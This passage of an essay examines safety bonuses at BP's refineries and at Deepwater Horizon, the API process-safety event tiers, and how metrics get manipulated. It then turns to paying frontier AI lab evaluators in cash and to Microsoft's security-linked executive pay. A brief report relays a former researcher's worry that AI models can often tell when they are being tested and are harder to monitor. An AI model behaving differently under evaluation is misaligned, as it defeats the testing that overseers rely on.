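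The model also has one worker making one choice, whereas no single person at Texas City chose between checking harnesses and repairing the gauge. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed the explosion on "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation." One can treat the two tasks as sharing the refinery's budget, but neither inquiry measured whether spending on injury prevention reduced spending on maintenance. The shift of effort in the model is a plausible inference about BP, but nobody has documented it.

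### A simple model of hiding

A worker can also earn a bonus by making the number look better. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted in a footnote that an employer would have to weigh this waste against the real work that a bonus encourages. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of what happened at BP.

Suppose the company pays b for each unit by which reported injuries fall. The worker can reduce them through real prevention, e, or by hiding injuries, h. Prevention costs the worker ce²/2 in time and trouble. Hiding costs kh²/2, which covers the risk of discovery and a bad conscience. The squares mean that each further step is harder than the last. The worker's gain is

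b(e + h) − ce²/2 − kh²/2

One more unit of prevention costs the worker ce and earns b, so the worker stops when ce = b. Hiding stops when kh = b. Therefore

e = b/c and h = b/k

The share of the reported improvement that comes from hiding is h ÷ (e + h), which simplifies to c/(c + k), so it doesn't depend on the size of the bonus.

If prevention takes four times as much effort as hiding, with c = 4 and k = 1, a bonus of b = 2 produces 0.5 units of prevention and 2 units of hiding. The company sees an improvement of 2.5 units, of which 80 percent is false. Doubling the bonus produces 1 unit of prevention and 4 of hiding, so 80 percent of the improvement is still false. The larger bonus does improve real safety, but the company now pays 20 instead of 10 for each unit of prevention.

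The false share falls if hiding injuries becomes harder. Suppose the company starts comparing the injury log with clinic records, which raises k from 1 to 16. The false share drops to 20 percent, while the amount of prevention stays the same.

Blame has the same effect as pay in this model. If getting in trouble with a supervisor over a reported injury is as bad for the worker as losing f in pay, then b + f replaces b in both formulas. The worker prevents more injuries and also hides more, and we can't tell from injury figures like BP's alone whether money or fear was responsible.

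The share stays constant because of the particular cost curves in the model. If people refuse to falsify a record for small sums but will do it for larger ones, a modest bonus may lead to no hiding and a big one to a great deal. When a scheme pays everyone according to the rate for a whole site, hiding a sprain also adds very little to the injured worker's own bonus, although colleagues may press that worker to keep quiet. The model also covers only events that count towards the bonus, which at BP excluded vapour clouds that hurt nobody.

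### Why a clean record says little about disasters

A company could instead pay for the result it wants, which is no explosions. Explosions are hard to hide, but they are so rare that even several years without one prove little about safety.

If a refinery has the same risk p of a disaster every year, its chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A refinery with a yearly risk of 1 in 50 has about a 90 percent chance of five years without a disaster (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904), and one with a risk of 1 in 500 has about a 99 percent chance. Although the second refinery is ten times safer, both will probably have the same record.

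Suppose an executive starts out thinking a refinery is equally likely to be the safer or the more dangerous kind. After five clean years, the executive should put the chance that it is the safer kind at only 52 percent. It would take about 162 clean years to reach 95 percent.

By the same arithmetic, a bonus for years without a disaster is a weak incentive. Suppose a manager receives $100,000 after five such years. Making the refinery ten times safer raises the manager's expected bonus by about $8,600, or $1,700 a year. If a disaster costs the company $1 billion, the same change saves the company an average of $18 million a year. If the manager also had a bonus for low costs, postponing repairs could easily earn more than $1,700 a year.

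Outcome measures work better for large groups. If 150 refineries run for five years, one would expect 15 disasters at the higher risk and one or two at the lower. A regulator or an industry association can learn from such totals, but no one can tell from them which manager deserves a bonus.

The calculation assumes that the risk is constant and that disasters are the only evidence of it, and neither assumption held at Texas City. The equipment was deteriorating, and BP had a record of earlier fires and releases to learn from. The rarity of explosions therefore only partly explains why BP misjudged the danger.

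### Other reasons to take care

People don't work only for bonuses. Kerr accepted that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about doing their jobs well whatever the formal rewards, but he thought the employer was then "only a fortunate bystander". Holmstrom and Milgrom included this motivation in their model, since without it nobody on a fixed wage would do any process safety work. Strong professional pride makes a bonus less harmful, because an engineer who has it will repair a broken gauge even if the bonus doesn't reward it. Psychologists disagree about whether pay weakens this motivation. If it does, the model understates the harm that bonuses do.

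Fear for one's own life is another motive to work safely, and it probably works well for someone on a scaffold. It does less to prevent explosions, because the people who make the decisions are often not the people in danger. Fear only helps people who can recognise a danger and act on it, and the contractors in the trailers at Texas City could do neither.

There is also good evidence that measured tasks can improve when companies emphasise them. In a statement reported by CBS News, the Baker Panel credited BP with "significant improvements in personal injury rates" before the explosion. Some of that may have been underreporting, but some of it was probably real, and the two mines that rewarded workers with trading stamps also had fewer serious injuries. This fits the theory, which depends on staff responding to bonuses, but it means that a company that drops a badly designed bonus may lose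 some real improvements.

The better objection is that these models leave out most of what managers do. *On the folly of hoping for A, simply because You are trying* (2008), a chapter on management control, criticises later researchers for reducing Kerr's broad idea of a reward system to bonus plans, as if measuring and paying were enough to get the behaviour an employer wants. Promotion, praise, supervision and rules matter too. Holmstrom and Milgrom regarded rules as a substitute for bonuses where results are hard to measure. The Texas City start-up procedure was a rule of this kind, but nobody with the power to enforce it did.

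## Did paying for process safety solve the problem?

After Texas City, BP and other companies began to pay bonuses for reducing leaks as well as injuries. This corrected the most obvious fault in BP's old bonus plan, which had no measure of the risk of an explosion, and probably made senior managers pay more attention to leaks. It is much harder to tell whether the change made refineries safer, and people can manipulate the new measures too.

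### How the industry counts leaks

A company that wants to pay bonuses for fewer leaks first has to define what counts as a leak. In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to agree on measures of process safety, some for nationwide public reporting and others for use inside each plant. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published a first set that December. In April 2010 API released Recommended Practice 754, an industry standard that sorts events into four tiers.

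The top two tiers cover releases of material that a plant did not plan or could not control. Under the American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), a release is Tier 1 if it kills a worker or injures one so badly that they miss a day's work. It also qualifies if officials tell people nearby to leave or stay indoors, if a fire or explosion does at least $100,000 of direct damage, or if enough material escapes within an hour. Tier 2 covers smaller consequences, such as a recordable injury or $2,500 of fire damage.

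The threshold for each tier depends on the substance and whether the release is indoors or outdoors. For flammable gas outdoors, Tier 1 starts at 500 kg in any one hour and Tier 2 at 50 kg. Indoors, where gas is more dangerous, the thresholds are 50 kg and 25 kg. For the most poisonous gases, Tier 1 starts at 5 kg outdoors.

Because of the one-hour limit, a larger leak can count as less serious. A leak of 600 kg of flammable gas in 20 minutes is a Tier 1 event. A leak of 450 kg an hour for ten hours releases 4,500 kg but stays in Tier 2, provided nobody is hurt and the gas does not ignite or force anyone to take shelter. At 40 kg an hour, a leak could last a week and release 6,720 kg without reaching Tier 2.

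| Tier | What it covers | Example | Leading or lagging | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | 500 kg of flammable gas escapes outdoors within an hour | Lagging | National public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | 50 kg of flammable gas escapes outdoors within an hour | Lagging, but also a warning of Tier 1 events | National public reporting |
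| 3 | Near misses and demands on safety systems | The level in a tower rises above its safe limit | Either, depending on the company | Inside the company or plant |
| 4 | How well people carry out safety work | An audit finds overdue inspections | Leading | Inside the company or plant |

The classification in the fourth column follows CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022). A near miss is a lagging measure because it has already happened, but many companies treat a rising number as a warning of something worse. The guide also describes a rise in near-miss reports as a good sign when a plant first sets up a reporting programme. A manager therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the plant has become more dangerous or its staff more willing to report, which makes Tier 3 a bad basis for pay. A bonus for having few near misses would have paid BP's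 Carson refinery very well, since it recorded only 36 a year.

API's definitions would have counted much of what the injury rate missed at Texas City. The furnace fire of March 2004, which caused $30 million of damage, would have been a Tier 1 event. A discharge from relief valves counts if it exceeds the threshold amount and reaches a potentially unsafe place, and flammable vapour at ground level makes a place unsafe whether or not anyone is there. Large enough clouds from the blowdown stack would therefore have counted as process safety events, though staff had filed most of them as pollution. Overfilling the tower would have been a Tier 3 event only if someone had set an upper limit for the liquid level, which nobody had done.

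To compare sites, companies turn the counts into rates using the same formula as for injuries, so a Tier 1 rate is the number of Tier 1 events per 200,000 hours worked. API chose hours worked partly because companies already have the figure. But the chance of a leak depends more on a plant's pipes and equipment than on how many people it employs. A refinery with four Tier 1 events and 3.6 million hours has a rate of 0.22. If it takes on contractors for another 400,000 hours, the rate falls to 0.20 even though it still has four events. API excludes hours spent on major construction projects because they would distort the rate in this way.

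Since 2021 the standard has also required companies to weight Tier 1 events by severity. An event can score 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories, including harm to people, fire damage and the amount released. The scores distinguish a large spill from a small one, but not the worst accidents from one another. An explosion that kills 15 workers scores 27 points for harm to people, the same as one that kills two.

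### What BP paid for after Texas City

In January 2007 the Baker Panel recommended that BP tie a significant part of the pay of refinery managers, supervisors and other workers to process safety. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University who studies industrial disasters, supported the idea with a warning. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), he pointed out that BP's rising count of leaks at Texas City had changed nothing because no senior manager had to answer for it. The obvious remedy was to build the count into managers' pay.

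A leak count is a much better basis for a bonus than a count of explosions. Texas City had hundreds of leaks and spills a year, enough for a meaningful yearly rate. Hopkins argued that frequency matters more than whether a measure is leading or lagging. If failures are frequent enough to form a rate, a company should drive that rate down. If they are too rare, it should count the more frequent events that lead up to them. A bonus for fewer leaks at Texas City would have shrunk in each of the two years before the explosion.

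*Risky Rewards* (2015), Hopkins and Maslen's study of bonuses in hazardous industries, describes BP's 2012 scheme for its most senior executives. Safety determined 30 percent of the annual bonus, the largest share Hopkins and Maslen had seen at any company. They judged that the scheme, whose measures included recordable injuries and "loss of containment" (leaks and spills), gave process safety at least as much weight as personal safety. At Texas City, health, safety and the environment together had typically made up less than a fifth of managers' performance contracts.

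BP's directors also began to follow more figures than the executives' bonus covered. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the directors now track fires and explosions, releases of flammable gas, oil spills, and overdue inspections and tests. Because managers can easily distort some leading indicators, BP may have been wise to watch overdue inspections without tying bonuses to them.

### Deepwater Horizon

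On 20 April 2010, the same month API released its standard, gas and oil burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that Transocean ran for BP. Company officials had flown out that day, partly to praise the crew for having had no injuries that required time off work. As at Texas City, the injury record was probably accurate, but it was no evidence that the well was safe.

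In July 2012 the CSB presented interim findings, reported in Insurance Journal, that Transocean had judged its safety mainly by the number of recordable injuries and a "Total Potential Severity Rate". After the blowout, Transocean gave itself a score of zero on the injury measure, but its severity score was still good enough for top managers to receive safety bonuses.

Judging by its name, the severity rate measured how badly incidents could have ended, which is close to what critics of injury rates had asked for. But a company-wide rate can look good even in a year when one of the company's rigs explodes, because the disaster is only one of many events in the total. By giving up the points for injuries, the company admitted that the year had not been safe. If the scheme had cancelled all safety pay after a disaster, the company would not have had to make that choice.

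The accident is a poor test of whether paying for process safety works, since neither company had properly tried it on the rig. API wrote its standard for refineries and petrochemical plants. Hopkins and Maslen describe the Gulf bonuses as much like those at Texas City, where most of the money rewarded production and low costs, and the safety part depended largely on injuries. The accident does show that BP had not applied the lesson of its refineries to its wells. The CSB's investigators concluded that, offshore, BP had concentrated on financial risks rather than process safety.

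The emphasis on injuries went well beyond pay. A document meant to combine BP's and Transocean's safety controls covered only six personal safety topics, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection. Transocean's 2004 assessment of the rig's major hazards produced 27 recommendations, almost all about personal safety and none about blowouts. The federal regulator shared this emphasis, which makes it hard to blame on bonuses. It had made BP a finalist for a safety award, using criteria that concentrated on injuries.

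The investigators thought that good process safety indicators might have revealed many of the problems beforehand. Their argument is most convincing for events a company can count. A little over a month before the blowout, the crew had been slow to respond when oil and gas began to enter the well, and the CSB suggested measuring how people respond to such events. The argument is less convincing for the pressure test meant to show whether the cement seal would hold, because the crew had no written procedure for the test and no criteria for passing it, and an indicator doesn't help until somebody notices that a procedure is missing.

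Hopkins and Maslen estimate that the blowout cost BP about $40 billion, a third of its market value at the time. They explain that managers may underspend on prevention despite the company's interest in avoiding such losses because, as with refinery maintenance, they may have moved to other jobs before a cut does any harm.

### What people inside the companies said

For *Risky Rewards*, Hopkins and Maslen studied 11 companies, mostly large multinationals, in oil and gas, petrochemicals and mining. They read documents on the bonus schemes and interviewed the senior people who could best explain them, along with some of the managers whose pay depended on them. They chose the companies to cover a range of schemes, so the results can't show how common a fault is. The sample included no national oil companies.

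The managers disliked the idea that money might influence their decisions about safety. Maslen and Hopkins concluded in *Do incentives work?*, a paper on the same companies, that it did. People want approval and recognition for their work, and a bonus is partly a judgment of how well they have done. Hopkins had earlier used this to explain why BP's injury rate seemed to respond to a bonus in which safety counted for so little. The explanation is reasonable, though the rate may have fallen for other reasons.

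Irwin and Colton, a firm that recruits safety staff, reviewed the book in *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021) and picked out several faults in the schemes. Companies paid the bonuses yearly, but the hazards take many years to cause an accident. Middle managers and their staff felt that nothing they did could change the safety results of a global company. There was also evidence that people had "fudged" numbers to keep them in the range that earned a bonus.

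One company put safety targets into the bonuses of its finance and commercial managers, who rarely had such targets. Those managers began to take safety seriously, and the effect spread. One participant said that "if a finance person says that safety comes first, people believe it". This is a single case told by people inside the company, but it is consistent with the evidence from Texas City, where pressure to meet budgets and schedules held up repairs.

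Their main recommendation was that a company that pays bonuses for financial results must also pay them for preventing major accidents. Otherwise managers would infer from their bonuses that accidents matter less. Hopkins had already proposed tailoring the targets to each senior manager's job. A personnel manager, for example, can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that the jobs most important to safety are always filled. A superior can judge such a goal without a number, and Hopkins described a chief executive who rated each manager against a list of written objectives. Another suggestion in the book was to hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for several years, but Irwin and Colton's reviewer thought this was unlikely to work in a modern company.

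At least one company in the study abandoned parts of its bonus scheme after reading the popular writer Daniel Pink, who argues that job satisfaction motivates people better than money. Its chief executive was to start conversations about the company's goals, and managers would continue them with their own staff.

A later study, *Rewarding safety performance* (Chadwick-Jones, 2022), was more negative. It drew on interviews with senior leaders at 27 companies in oil and gas, aviation, nuclear power and related industries. Leaders at 26 of them said that paying for safety results had harmful effects, mostly underreporting. About 85 percent of the oil and gas companies paid for such results, against roughly 20 percent of those in aviation and nuclear power, where an accident can be at least as disastrous. The percentages are rough because there were so few companies in each industry, but they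 show that some companies in dangerous industries manage without such bonuses.

Chadwick-Jones and her colleagues then interviewed 48 employees, at every level, of a multinational energy company whose bonus depended partly on recordable injuries and partly on releases of hazardous material. Nearly all of them thought the bonus made no tangible difference to safety. They did not understand how the company calculated it, or they felt they could not control a company-wide result. Even so, many supported keeping safety in the bonus because it signalled that safety mattered alongside profit.

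The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hopkins and Maslen listened mainly to senior managers, who set budgets and have their own performance reviews. Most of the energy company's employees could not noticeably change a worldwide count of leaks, so including it in their bonus gave them little reason to act differently. A company could reasonably conclude that it should tie bonuses to process safety for senior managers but not for plant workers, which is narrower than what the Baker Panel recommended. But both studies rely on what people said about bonuses, and neither compares leaks before and after a company changed its bonus scheme.

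The energy company removed the injury measure from its bonus but kept the process safety measure while it phased out safety-based bonuses altogether.

### Can people manipulate the new measures too?

Hopkins thought that some process safety measures were much easier to manipulate than others. If a manager's bonus depends on the action-item closure rate, the share of required safety fixes completed on time, the manager can raise it by doing each fix less thoroughly. If it depends on how many people have had training, the manager can shorten the courses. Managers can do both without lying and with a clear conscience. Hiding a leak or a failed alarm takes some dishonesty, so Hopkins preferred to count failures. His argument counts against the leading indicators that many reformers want companies to pay for, since most of these measure activity.

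But honest people can also bias a count of leaks. Engineers can't weigh gas that has escaped, so they estimate the amount from such things as the size of the hole, the pressure and how long the leak lasted. Suppose flammable gas escaped at 17 kg a minute. A 30-minute leak would total 510 kg and belong in Tier 1, while a 29-minute leak would total 493 kg and belong in Tier 2. An engineer who isn't sure when the leak began can choose 29 minutes without lying.

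CCPS addresses part of this problem by telling companies to assume a release lasted one hour if nobody can work out the duration. That assumption puts a large spill in the higher tier. The rule doesn't help when the company has a rough idea of the duration, as it often will.

API's reporting rules also let a company classify a substance by laboratory analysis or by the supplier's safety data sheet, and choose between two systems of hazard categories that are not exactly equivalent. API tells companies to apply the same method to every release, but nothing prevents a company from choosing the more favourable method at the start.

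The cost of a fire includes repairs and cleanup but not lost production, so a fire that stops a unit for a month can stay in Tier 2 if the repairs cost $90,000. A small leak that injures a worker is a Tier 1 event if a doctor finds the worker unfit to work the next day, and a Tier 2 event if the injury is only recordable. Any pressure on doctors and supervisors to play down injuries therefore also affects the process safety figures.

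Staff at the energy company told Chadwick-Jones's team that the bonus could lead people to move incidents into less serious categories. The company's scheme covered both injuries and releases, and her article does not separate the two. Neither her article nor Irwin and Colton's review describes anyone lowering the estimate of a leak to keep it under a threshold, so this is a plausible risk, not a finding. An auditor could check for it by comparing the number of releases estimated at just under 500 kg with the number just over. A large surplus below the threshold would be suspicious.

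The number of reported events can also fall for innocent reasons. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor releases of strong acids and alkalis from Tier 1 to the lowest category of Tier 2, and dropped outdoor releases of moderate acids and alkalis from Tier 2. They had concluded that these leaks did less harm than leaks of toxic or flammable material. CCPS warned that the change might reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount released, and that clearer definitions of other terms could have the same effect. Comparisons of rates from before and after 2021 need to account for these changes.

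API collects reports of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events from participating companies every year and publishes totals for American refineries. These totals can show whether the industry is reporting fewer serious leaks, but not whether bonuses were responsible. They combine companies that pay for process safety with companies that don't, and the standard itself, new equipment and closer inspection could also have reduced leaks over the same years. Separating these causes would require each company's figures from before and after it changed its bonuses.

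### What has changed since 2005

By March 2025, when the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed the twenty years since the Texas City explosion, it had closed 25 of the 26 recommendations it made afterward. In its review, the Board credited the industry with better measures of process safety, but it gave no figures on whether leaks, fires or deaths had become rarer and did not mention bonuses.

The changes most likely to have saved lives are physical ones, which work whether or not anyone's pay depends on them. API now bars light wooden trailers from hazardous areas, and since 2014 its guidance has required flares or other safer alternatives to open-air venting where a vapour cloud could explode. Another API standard limits working hours, because some employees in important jobs at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, moved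 its contractors' trailers out in the early 2000s and later required blast-resistant ones during maintenance shutdowns. An operator who was inside its thick-walled control room when the refinery exploded in 2018 said the room had been worth the money.

Refineries have continued to have similar accidents. After a fatal release and fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, one of the five sites the Baker Panel had examined, the CSB again urged companies to learn from earlier accidents and prevent recurring failures such as the overflow of process vessels. One accident can't show that the new measures failed, but BP's experience at Texas City was not enough to prevent it.

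In the recommendation that remains open, the CSB asked OSHA to require a safety review before a company cuts its budget, reduces staff or reorganises in a way that could affect process safety. BP had made such changes at Texas City without a review, and the CSB concluded that the explosion would have been less likely if BP had assessed the risks. As of March 2025, the CSB still listed OSHA's response as unacceptable.

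## Who proposes to pay AI lab staff for safety?

BP rewarded its refinery staff for output and low costs through yearly bonuses. Frontier AI labs rely much more on equity (shares in the company or rights to receive them). A safety bonus would probably be small beside that equity, so anyone who wants to pay lab staff for safety has to take it into account.

### How the labs pay their staff

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave its staff of about 4,000 an average of roughly $1.5 million each in stock-based pay. The Wall Street Journal drew the figure from data that OpenAI gave its investors, and Jacobs cited it around the end of 2025 in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. The Journal calculated that this was 34 times the usual level at 18 other large technology companies just before they went public. OpenAI expected stock pay to equal 46 percent of its revenue in 2025,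 against about 6 percent at those companies. The typical employee probably received less than $1.5 million, because competition for a few star researchers had pushed some packages far higher.

Companies pay in shares partly to save cash and partly to keep people. Shares usually vest in stages, so employees come to own them only if they stay.

Equity also gives staff a stake in releasing new models. Investors value a lab by the revenue they expect it to earn, and much of that revenue depends on the next model. If a lab holds a model back because it looks dangerous, the lab's shares will probably fall, or rise more slowly.

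Suppose an employee holds $4 million in shares and expects a cancelled release to cut their value by 5 percent, or $200,000. A dangerous release could ruin the company and wipe out the shares, so equity gives staff some reason for caution. But if the employee puts the chance of ruin at 1 percent, the expected loss from going ahead is $40,000. On money alone, the employee gains from the release unless the chance of ruin is above 5 percent, however many shares the employee owns. The calculation leaves out harm to everybody else, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

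Most employees can't stop a release, so this conflict may rarely affect what they do. One engineer among 4,000 has about as little influence on the share price as a plant worker has on a multinational's leak count. The conflict matters most for the executives who decide on releases and the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, since their judgement can stop a product from being released.

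Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up his shares when he resigned in September 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had worked there for four months and that no shares vested before six. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead labs to skip steps in overseeing their models, which were becoming harder to monitor and could often tell when they were being tested.

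Coxon's warning is more credible because he gave up the shares. But his case can't show that equity keeps other people quiet, and he never claimed that it had kept him quiet. He also still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had not cut all his financial ties to the industry. OpenAI had by then dropped its six-month wait, so someone who left after four months there might have kept some shares.

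### Paying evaluators in cash

The proposal that deals most directly with this conflict has circulated among AI safety researchers since 2024. Under it, labs would pay cash instead of equity to the people who judge whether new models are safe to build and release. An evaluator who recommended stopping a release would then lose nothing when the share price fell.

This proposal removes a reward for going ahead rather than adding one for safety, so it needs no safety metric. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for paying less for competing tasks supports the idea. An evaluator on a fixed wage has no financial reason to find a model either safe or dangerous.

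The obvious objection is cost. In 2024, advocates and critics of the idea estimated that a mid-level engineer at a large lab earned roughly $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand engineers would cost nearly $600 million a year. But evaluators make up a small part of a lab's staff. If OpenAI had 100 evaluators who each received its average stock pay, replacing their shares would cost about $150 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the roughly $6 billion in stock it gave out.

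A less obvious objection is that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. Colleagues may take a warning more seriously if it costs the person who gives it a lot of money, as Coxon's resignation did. Owning shares may also make evaluators seem like ordinary members of the company rather than a separately paid group of outsiders whom managers can ignore.

The reply is that a lab should respond to an evaluator's evidence, whatever the evaluator stands to lose by giving a warning. If a lab acts only when the person warning it has suffered, its risk management is already broken. Labs should work that way, but the objection is about how they actually behave, and Texas City shows that managers can ignore well-founded warnings for years. Even so, the loyalty argument is weak on the most important point, which is whether staff give warnings at all. Equity makes a warning more convincing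 because it discourages people from giving one, and a lab never hears the warnings that people withhold to protect their equity.

A lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. The people with the most influence over a release include senior executives, who usually own the most shares and would be the hardest to switch to cash pay. Pay would also have to change each time staff moved between building models and testing them, which might discourage good researchers from taking testing jobs. Some supporters would go further and remove equity for all technical and policy staff, though that would cost far more.

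Others have suggested replacing ordinary shares with "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Another proposal would pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then award them a huge prize. Critics of this proposal replied that only people with other income could afford to take the job, and that evaluators short of money would be easy to influence.

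Paying evaluators in cash would leave other pressures in place. An evaluator may still own shares from an earlier job, and a boss who holds equity may still decide the evaluator's next raise.

### Rewarding safety work directly

Other proposals would tie existing rewards partly to safety. A lab could put safety targets into its executives' bonuses, or count safety work in the reviews that decide raises and promotions. If the lab's shares trade publicly, shareholders could propose a resolution asking the board to do either.

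The main argument for all of these proposals is that rewarded work draws effort away from unrewarded work. A researcher might spend three months finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The work produces no revenue, and a worrying result may delay a release. A colleague might spend the same three months making the model better at writing code, which customers will pay for. If the colleague gets the promotion, other researchers will see which kind of work the lab values, whatever it promises in its published policies. This is Kerr's point about rewarding one thing while hoping for another, and it applies even if everyone at the lab cares about safety, because they still have to choose how to spend their time.

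Pay can also show what a company takes seriously. If an AI lab included safety in the bonuses of the people who set release dates, it might persuade other staff that it cares about safety. One company that Hopkins and Maslen studied did this with its finance managers.

But a safety bonus has to compete with the equity. In the example above, a cancelled release cost the employee $200,000, so a $50,000 safety bonus would offset only a quarter of the loss. A bonus large enough to offset all of it would have to grow with the company's value, and it would tie a great deal of money to whatever measure the lab chose. That is dangerous if the measure misses important work, as in the model of the worker with two tasks. This is a reason to try cash pay for evaluators first, since cash pay removes the competing reward without requiring a good measure of safety.

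In reviews and promotions, a manager can give credit for a careful investigation that found nothing, which is hard to reward with a formula. A promotion at a lab probably also brings more shares, so more money is at stake than in most bonus plans. But the manager doing the review usually owns shares too and may have a release date to meet.

Shareholder resolutions are the slowest of these routes, and no resolution asking a frontier lab to tie pay to the safety of its models seems to have come to a vote. Shareholders already have some say on pay at listed companies. Microsoft, for example, holds an annual advisory vote on its executives' pay, and more than 91 percent of the votes in 2024 were in favour. But that vote covers the whole package, so the directors can't learn from it whether shareholders want safety to count for more.

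### What the labs have published

As far as public documents show, no frontier lab had tied staff pay to a metric for the safety of its AI models by December 2026, so the idea is still a proposal.

The labs have made other commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a lab must use stronger safeguards. Eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. All twelve include some form of accountability, which METR describes as oversight from inside and outside the company, but a board or an outside reviewer can provide that without affecting anyone's pay.

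A lab may also have a scheme that it hasn't published. Listed companies in the United States have to disclose how they pay their top executives, but private companies generally don't, and few of either publish the rules for reviewing ordinary staff. The figures for OpenAI's stock pay came from documents meant for investors.

Microsoft, which develops AI models, comes closest to the kind of scheme reformers want. Since 2024 it has based part of its executives' pay on security. But the scheme rewards them for protecting Microsoft's systems and customers from hackers, and does not directly reward them for keeping its AI models from causing harm. Microsoft's AI safety policy covers models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, yet an executive's security score would not necessarily fall if a model did so.

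### Microsoft's security pay

Microsoft adopted the scheme after two serious breaches. In May and June 2023, hackers thought to be Chinese got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, some of them senior US officials. In January 2024 the company disclosed that Russian state hackers had accessed its executives' email. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined the first breach, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and urged the company to hold all its senior leaders accountable for fixing it, GeekWire reported.

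The following month, Microsoft announced in *Security above all else* (2024) that part of its senior leadership team's pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." In June the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that from 1 July security would determine one-third of each senior leader's individual performance evaluation for the bonus, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024).

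Security made up one-third of Nadella's individual evaluation but a much smaller part of his pay. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), issued to shareholders before their annual meeting, describes how the company set his pay for the year to June 2025, the first under the scheme. The individual evaluation decided 30 percent of his cash bonus, so security decided 10 percent. His target bonus was $7.5 million, and his target stock award was $50 million. The table uses these percentages to break down the total of $60 million.

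| Part of Nadella's target pay | What it depended on | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Nothing | $2.5 million | 4.2% |
| Cash bonus, financial part | Revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 8.75% |
| Cash bonus, security | Directors' judgement | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Cash bonus, products, customers and stakeholders | Directors' judgement | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
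| Cash bonus, culture | Directors' judgement | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Stock award | Revenue growth in four businesses, adjusted for shareholder returns | $50 million | 83.3% |

Growth in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, and related cloud services determined 35 percent of the stock award, or $17.5 million at target, which is 23 times the amount tied to security. That growth includes sales of AI services, so Nadella had much more to gain from selling AI than from a good security score.

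The stock award does give executives an indirect reason to care about security. Microsoft adjusts it for how the company's shares perform against those of other large American companies over three years, so a breach that drove customers away could reduce it. But investors would have to notice the damage, and poor security, like thinning pipes at a refinery, can do no visible harm for years.

Security may count for slightly more in other executives' pay, because the individual evaluation decides half of their cash bonus. If security is a third of that half, it accounts for about a sixth of the bonus. For Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that would be about $417,000, or 1.8 percent of her $23 million target pay. By comparison, BP's 2012 scheme based 30 percent of its top executives' annual bonus on safety.

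The independent members of Microsoft's board judged Nadella's performance, and the board's pay committee judged the other executives. They used no formula for security but could consider indicators such as faster automated responses to attacks, customers' trust, the reduction of cyber risks and a "security mindset culture". The independent members also considered Nadella's own evaluation of his year.

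The directors gave Nadella 140 percent for security, on a scale where 100 percent meets the target and 200 percent is the maximum. It was the lowest of his three individual scores, behind 160 percent for products and customers and 155 percent for culture. Their reasons included his putting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the Secure Future Initiative, the company's security programme, and Microsoft's help with security at more than 700 rural hospitals. They also credited him with measurable progress on all six parts of the programme, but published no measurements.

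Most of these reasons describe effort, and none is a count of breaches or overdue repairs. Shareholders can't tell from them whether Microsoft became harder to attack. Hopkins's doubts about measures of activity apply here too. Still, it helps to let directors judge, because they could give a low score after a bad breach even if every planned project had finished on time.

The security score earned Nadella $1.05 million, $300,000 more than the target. A score of zero would have cut his reported pay for the year, roughly $97 million, by about 1 percent. The reported figure values his stock awards differently from his target pay. Microsoft published only combined individual scores for the other executives, so outsiders can't work out how any of them did on security. Three of them, including Hood, received 156.67 percent, and the marketing chief received 140 percent.

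Nadella's cash bonus rose to $9.56 million in that first year from $5.2 million the year before, when he had asked for a reduction, according to GeekWire. Strong financial results accounted for most of it. The following year his bonus rose again, to $10.3 million, according to Seattle Times figures cited in Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* His total pay fell to $90.6 million, which *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) attributed to weaker revenue from Xbox, the company's video game business. Xbox revenue made up 15 percent of the stock measures in 2025, which made it worth ten times as much to Nadella as security.

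### Security in every employee's review

On 5 August 2024 Kathleen Hogan, Microsoft's chief people officer, told staff that security would become a "core priority" in everyone's performance reviews. Each employee sets security goals and discusses progress on them with a manager. Some goals are common to the whole company, and employees can add others that suit their jobs.

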